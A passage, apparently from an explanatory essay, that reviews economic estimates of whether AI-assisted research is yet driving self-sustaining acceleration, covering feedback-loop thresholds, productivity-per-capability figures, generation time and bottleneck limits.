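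*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, applies a similar condition to AI as it is now, when people still do much of the research. Progress can keep accelerating without help from other inputs if

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of ability) × (extra ability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, a 15-fold yearly increase in effective compute would add about 18 points a year, close to the 14 to 16 points observed.

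With these values, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15% to sustain an acceleration. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using a recent model, so if AI added nothing at the start of that period, productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

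They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. With those figures, the same calculation gives 2% to 4% per point, so the feedback loop would need to be about four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam similarly estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. Anthropic's 9% would then exceed it. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, productivity rose by about 19% per point, more than even the original 15% threshold. But if research effort has been growing faster than threefold because companies now run so many coding agents, the return to research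 is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests that AI's help may already matter. It doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because a one-time gain in productivity could also double the pace. In a July note, two members of Cunningham's team at METR (2026) listed several possible bottlenecks, but they found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

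*Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. As companies add more agents and compute, more of the work becomes repetitive or wasted, so progress may be closer to linear than exponential.

The time it takes to build each generation of models could also limit growth. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Anthropic's 14-day wait would keep this time from approaching zero if every company had to follow it and no successor could be built without the newest model. But it would allow up to 26 generations a year, so growth could still be extremely fast.

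An acceleration could also end abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one. As with Amdahl's law, the other process then limits the total gain. If both initially use the same amount of compute, making one 10 times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, but improving it further can't raise the total gain above twofold. A company's models could improve very quickly for a few months, then barely improve until researchers found a way to make the other process more efficient.
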